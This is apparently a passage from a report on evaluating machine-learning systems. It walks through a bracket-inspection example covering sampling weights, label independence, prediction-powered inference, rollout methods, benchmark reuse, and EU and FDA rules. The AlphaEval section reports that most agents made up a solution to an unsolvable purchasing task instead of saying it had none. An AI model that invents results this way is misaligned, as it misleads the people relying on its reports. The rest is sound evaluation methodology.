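Suppose 2% of brackets arrive covered in oil. A sample of 1,500 photographs in natural proportions would include about 30 oily brackets, too few to learn much about them. The company instead samples 1,000 photographs of dry brackets and 500 of oily ones. The software is right about 91% of the dry brackets and 60% of the oily ones.

The raw score on this sample is 80.7%, which is far too low because a third of its brackets are oily. The company corrects it using the weighted sum from the start of this report with the real proportions: 0.98 × 91% + 0.02 × 60% = 90.4%. Ignoring the correlation within cameras, the margin for oily brackets shrinks from about 17 points to 4, while the margin for overall accuracy grows only from 1.5 points to 1.7.

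Cracked brackets are harder to oversample, because nobody knows which ones they are until an inspector has looked. The company can instead check a larger share of the brackets that the software scraps. Suppose the software scraps 10,000 brackets in a month and lets 990,000 through. Inspectors check 1,000 of the scrapped brackets, so each stands for 10, and 990 of the others, so each stands for 1,000. They find that 400 of the scrapped brackets they check are cracked, which implies that the software correctly scrapped about 4,000. The estimated share of cracked brackets that the software caught then depends almost entirely on how many cracked ones inspectors find in the sample of 990.

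| Cracks found among the 990 brackets let through | Estimated number missed | Estimated share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 57% |

If the true share is 80%, the first two results each have about a 37% chance. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a single bracket can move it by 20 points. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the number of brackets that each checked bracket represents. By this measure, the 1,990 checked brackets estimate overall accuracy about as precisely as 1,010 equally weighted brackets would. The estimate of missed cracks is much less precise, since it may depend entirely on one or two brackets.

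Checking more of the brackets that the software nearly scrapped would help, because missed cracks are probably concentrated there. The company must still check some of the brackets that the software classified with high confidence, or it will never find the errors among them. Capping the largest weights would make the estimate less variable but bias it. The company could also run a few hundred brackets with known cracks down the line, but if staff made the cracks with a hammer, they may be easier to see than natural ones.

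### Independent labels

Inspectors should label each bracket without seeing the software's output. The company also shouldn't accept a label just because it matches that output. This shortcut probably inflated the score of the software tested in the 2019 study of Thai eye photographs.

Where possible, the label should also come from better evidence than the photograph. Inspectors can brush on a dye that seeps into cracks too fine to see. They need the bracket itself, so the company has to choose its sample while the belt is running and have a worker set those brackets aside. If it sampled from the log a month later, it would have only photographs, because the brackets would already have gone to customers.

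If two inspectors each spend a minute on every one of 2,520 brackets, labelling takes 84 hours of their combined time. Using one inspector would halve that time, but the company would not learn how often inspectors disagree. If they disagree about one bracket in ten, a difference of one point between two versions of the software may depend on which inspector was on duty.

To compare two versions, the company should run both on the same brackets. Suppose the new version corrects 4% of the old one's decisions but gets wrong another 2% that the old one got right, a net gain of two points. The company would need about 570 brackets to measure that gain to within two points. If it used a separate sample for each version, it would need almost 1,600 brackets in each.

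### Machine labels with human corrections

A larger, slower vision model could label 20,000 photographs overnight, but its labels may be biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine many machine predictions with a few human labels to get confidence intervals that are valid without any assumption about the model's accuracy.

Suppose inspectors check 600 of the software's decisions. They find that 540 were right, or 90%. The vision model judges the same 600 decisions and says that 558 were right, or 93%, so it is three points too generous. On 20,000 other photographs, it says that 94% of the decisions were right. The simplest correction is to subtract the three points, which gives 91%. The general formula is

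estimate = λM₂ + (H − λM₁),

where H is the inspectors' average on the checked photographs, M₁ is the machine's average on those photographs, and M₂ is its average on the others. The company chooses λ, which sets how much the machine's labels count.

| λ | Estimated accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (inspectors only) | 90.0% | 2.4 points |
| 1 (simple correction) | 91.0% | 2.1 points |
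| 0.64 (best choice here) | 90.6% | 2.0 points |

These margins assume that the inspectors marked 60 of the 600 decisions as wrong, and that the machine marked 42 as wrong, including 30 of those 60. With inspectors alone, the company would need 865 labels for a margin of 2 points, so with the machine it needs 265 fewer labels, a reduction of 31%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when there are many machine labels, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and machine labels. Here the correlation is 0.56, and its square is 0.32. The machine's bias doesn't matter, because the formula removes it. A machine that tended to give the opposite judgement to the inspectors would also be useful, because λ would then be negative. Gao and colleagues tested the method by comparing systems on six sets of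 machine translations, and found that using the same inputs for each system was generally more efficient there too.

A poor model can widen the margin if λ stays at 1, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. If the vision model's labels had no relation to the inspectors', the margin would grow from 2.4 to about 3.2 points. *PPI++* therefore chooses λ from the data, so that useless predictions get little weight.

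The correction also depends on how the company picks the 600 brackets. The formula in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases are random draws from the same population. If the inspectors all work at one factory, the three-point correction may be wrong for the other two factories.

The method is also less useful for very rare faults. A random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT replies would probably contain at most one case of harassment, too few to correct OpenAI's graders.

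### Tasks without an answer key

Office work is harder to score than whether a bracket is cracked, because the people who ask for the work may not have written down what they want. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved the product. They then worked with seven companies to turn the companies' real requirements into 94 test tasks.

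This took about a month per company, with meetings at least once a week. One company said it needed software for "converting Word documents to JSON", a structured data format. In the meetings, the researchers learned that the work meant identifying the phases of a clinical trial, finding the rules that trigger each step, matching them to fields on a form, and checking the limits on each field. For a recruitment task, the researchers took the right answer from a real decision by recruiters. The agent receives 24 CVs for an internship and must choose six, and its score depends on how well its choices match the applicants who got interviews. The score therefore measures agreement with the recruiters, who may have overlooked a good candidate. Each company's tasks then went through three or four rounds of revision.

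The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 64.4 out of 100. The same model scored 61.9 in Cursor, 61.3 in GitHub Copilot and 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex, so the product around a model can matter a lot. Only the best combination was run more than once, with a standard deviation of 1.83 points over three runs. Lu and colleagues also report 1.83 as the 95% margin, but with three runs the margin should be about 4.5 points, which is larger than the gaps to Cursor and Copilot but smaller than the gap to Codex. Opus 4.6 also judged many of the tasks, which may have biased the scores towards its own work, although two experts agreed with its judgements on 85% and 90% of the points they checked.

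Newer models would probably score higher, so *AlphaEval* is now mainly useful for its method and the failures it uncovered. When a purchasing task had no possible solution because its requirements conflicted, most agents made one up instead of saying so. A test consisting only of solvable tasks would have missed this. An answer key for such work also goes out of date. Several of the companies involved raised their standards during the project as agents improved. Some were also reluctant to share their criteria, which contain knowledge competitors would want.

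### A test for missing inputs

The bracket company can use its log to test how the software behaves when information is missing.

1. List every input that the decision uses.
2. Find how often each one is absent or late in the log, and which ones go missing together.
3. Take labelled cases with complete inputs and remove inputs in the same pattern.
4. Record whether the software decides correctly, makes an error, asks for the input or abstains by sending the bracket to an inspector.

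In the log, the part number is missing in 3% of decisions and the thickness in 6%. If the two failures were independent, both would be missing in about 0.2% of decisions. The real figure is 2%, because a faulty network switch on one line delays both.

| Missing | Share of decisions | Correct | Wrong | Asks | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 92% | 7% | 0% | 1% |
| Part number only | 1% | 40% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
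| Thickness only | 4% | 70% | 29% | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 2% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% |

The software is right 89% of the time when results are weighted by how often each pattern occurs, compared with 92% on complete cases. It handles a missing part number well, usually by asking a worker to scan the bracket again. But when the thickness reading is late, it fills in a typical value and carries on. The 6% of decisions made without a thickness reading account for 21% of all errors, so the company should fix those first.

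The removals have to be realistic. Barcodes often fail because the bracket is oily, so when a part number is missing in practice, the photograph often shows an oily bracket. The company should therefore delete part numbers mostly from the records of oily brackets, and compare the results with real cases in which the number was missing. The masking experiments on medical cases also relied on unrealistic removals.

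Software that can look for missing information may cope better than this test suggests. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, ran 15 data-processing tasks with and without a summary of how the input files were organised. They also let the models open the files, run code and revise their work. In 11 of the 15 tasks, these abilities helped more than the summary did. Some of the benefit came from correcting mistakes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of finding missing information. If a system can request an input again in use, the test should let it do so and count the time that takes.

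### Replay, shadow runs and limited release

Once a new version has passed these tests, the company can try it in conditions closer to real use by replaying logged inputs, running it silently beside the old version, or letting it control a few lines.

| | Replay | Shadow run | Limited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Recorded | Live | Live |
| Does anyone act on the output? | No | No | Yes, on a few lines |
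| Can testers repeat a rare event? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it reveal delays and lost connections? | Only those in the log | Yes | Yes |
| Does it reveal how workers respond? | No | No | Yes |
| Can a mistake do harm? | No | No | Yes, but on a small scale |

Replay is the cheapest method, and the company can test every version on photographs from the same hour of bad lighting. But the log contains only what the old system recorded, so it won't have a second photograph from another angle if the new version needs one.

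A shadow run would show that the new version takes 0.5 seconds on the factory's computers when the belt allows only 0.4. It also keeps the software from influencing its own test, as in the sepsis study at Mass General Brigham. But because nobody acts on the software's decisions during a shadow run, it can't show whether acting on them would help.

The effects of the software's own actions appear only after release. If the new version sends more brackets for repair, the repair bench may fall behind and workers may start to rush. Workers who notice that oily brackets go to repair may begin wiping them, which would improve the photographs. Once a bracket is scrapped, nobody finds out whether it would have held. If the company later trains the software only on brackets that reached customers, the training data will leave out any good brackets the software scrapped, so training won't correct those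 mistakes. Inspectors should therefore keep checking a random sample from the scrap.

The company should choose the release lines at random and compare them with the others over the same weeks. If managers pick the newest lines, they may mistake the effect of clean lenses for an improvement in the software. Even a fair comparison can miss effects that depend on scale. For example, the repair bench may cope with extra brackets from a tenth of the lines but not from all of them.

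Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a procedure of this kind for language-model agents, sold by their company, FlowX.AI. Each change must first pass a fixed test set. It then receives a small share of live traffic, for instance 10%, and the system automatically returns to the old version if the results get worse. In their illustration, the fixed set has 50 cases and the new version gets about 88% of them right. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 9 points, so most of the evidence would have to come from live traffic, where mistakes affect customers.

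### Holding back, reusing and refreshing

The company should keep its latest data for the final test. It might train the software on photographs from January to September, choose settings on October's, and test on November's and December's. If it split the whole year at random instead, photographs taken seconds apart could end up in both the training and test sets, and the software could score well by remembering what it was trained on. A split by date is also closer to real use, because software in use always receives inputs from after its training. But the final test then covers only one season, and a good score in December may not hold in August, when the factories are hot.

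A test set becomes a little less useful each time developers check results on it. Suppose they try 100 versions of a system that are all truly 90% accurate, score each on 865 cases and keep the best. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best score will be about 92.5% by luck. Luck would raise the best score less if the versions were similar, since they would get the same cases right and wrong.

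Experience with public benchmarks has been reassuring. Models kept their ranking on the new ImageNet photographs, and *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 online competitions that found little serious overfitting. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best score, and those improvements reveal little about the individual test cases.

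Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection weakens when a test scores versions on many criteria, because a version can then be the best in many ways. In the worst case with a fixed number of criteria, the test set must grow with the logarithm of the number of versions tried. With enough criteria, it must grow with the square root of that number. Going from 100 versions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

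Allouah and Duchi also attacked four collections of language-model tests by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final combination. That combination falsely appeared to be the best in 95% of trials when the feedback gave separate scores for each task, and in 49% when it gave only an overall score. The attack was deliberate and used far more submissions than most companies would make. They do not establish how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

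This creates a conflict for the bracket company, which needs separate scores for each factory, shift and surface to find out where the software fails. The company can resolve most of the conflict by keeping two test sets. Developers use the first every day and see all the detailed results. A colleague outside the team keeps the second, runs it only before a release and records each use.

Every three months, the company adds newly labelled brackets to the second set and moves the oldest ones to the first. It should do this sooner after a change such as a new lens or bracket design. It also keeps a small set that never changes, to help explain a lower score. If the same software does worse on the new brackets but as well as before on the unchanged set, the inputs have become harder.

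### Privacy and legal requirements

Photographs of brackets contain little personal information beyond an occasional hand, but medical records and chatbot conversations contain a great deal. Removing it can distort the test, as it may have done in OpenAI's replays. An organisation can instead keep the originals on a secure server, test each new version there and delete records after a fixed time. If the company deleted everything after three months, however, it would have no winter photographs to use in summer.

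Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also take account of the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, to the extent that its purpose requires. The Act doesn't specify a sample size or a test for "sufficiently representative", but a company that sampled by site, device and condition would have a good argument that it met the standard.

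These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

The AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires providers to state the accuracy they measured and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. But the Act doesn't generally require these logs to contain the raw inputs, so a company could comply and still be unable to build a test set from them.

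Article 60 covers testing in real-world conditions before a system goes on the market. The provider needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A limited release before sale would need to meet these conditions, and a shadow run might too. The European Union's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this option to high-risk systems in regulated products. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the change has applied since 2 August 2026.

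The amending law also allows more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to its introduction, quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function. The bracket software is therefore probably not high-risk if it looks for faults that only affect appearance or fit. If its purpose were to protect people from dangerous cracks, the company would need to examine the definition more closely.

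The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that medical device manufacturers show that their test data represent the intended patients and are independent of the development data. It also discusses plans for monitoring performance after sale. The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of guidance that it will publish if resources allow.

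FDA has already finalized a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which explains how a manufacturer can get approval in advance for future changes to a device's software. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the data it will collect, and the tests each new version must pass. An eye-screening company could use such a plan to retrain its software on photographs from new cameras without applying again each time, provided it kept to the tests it had promised.
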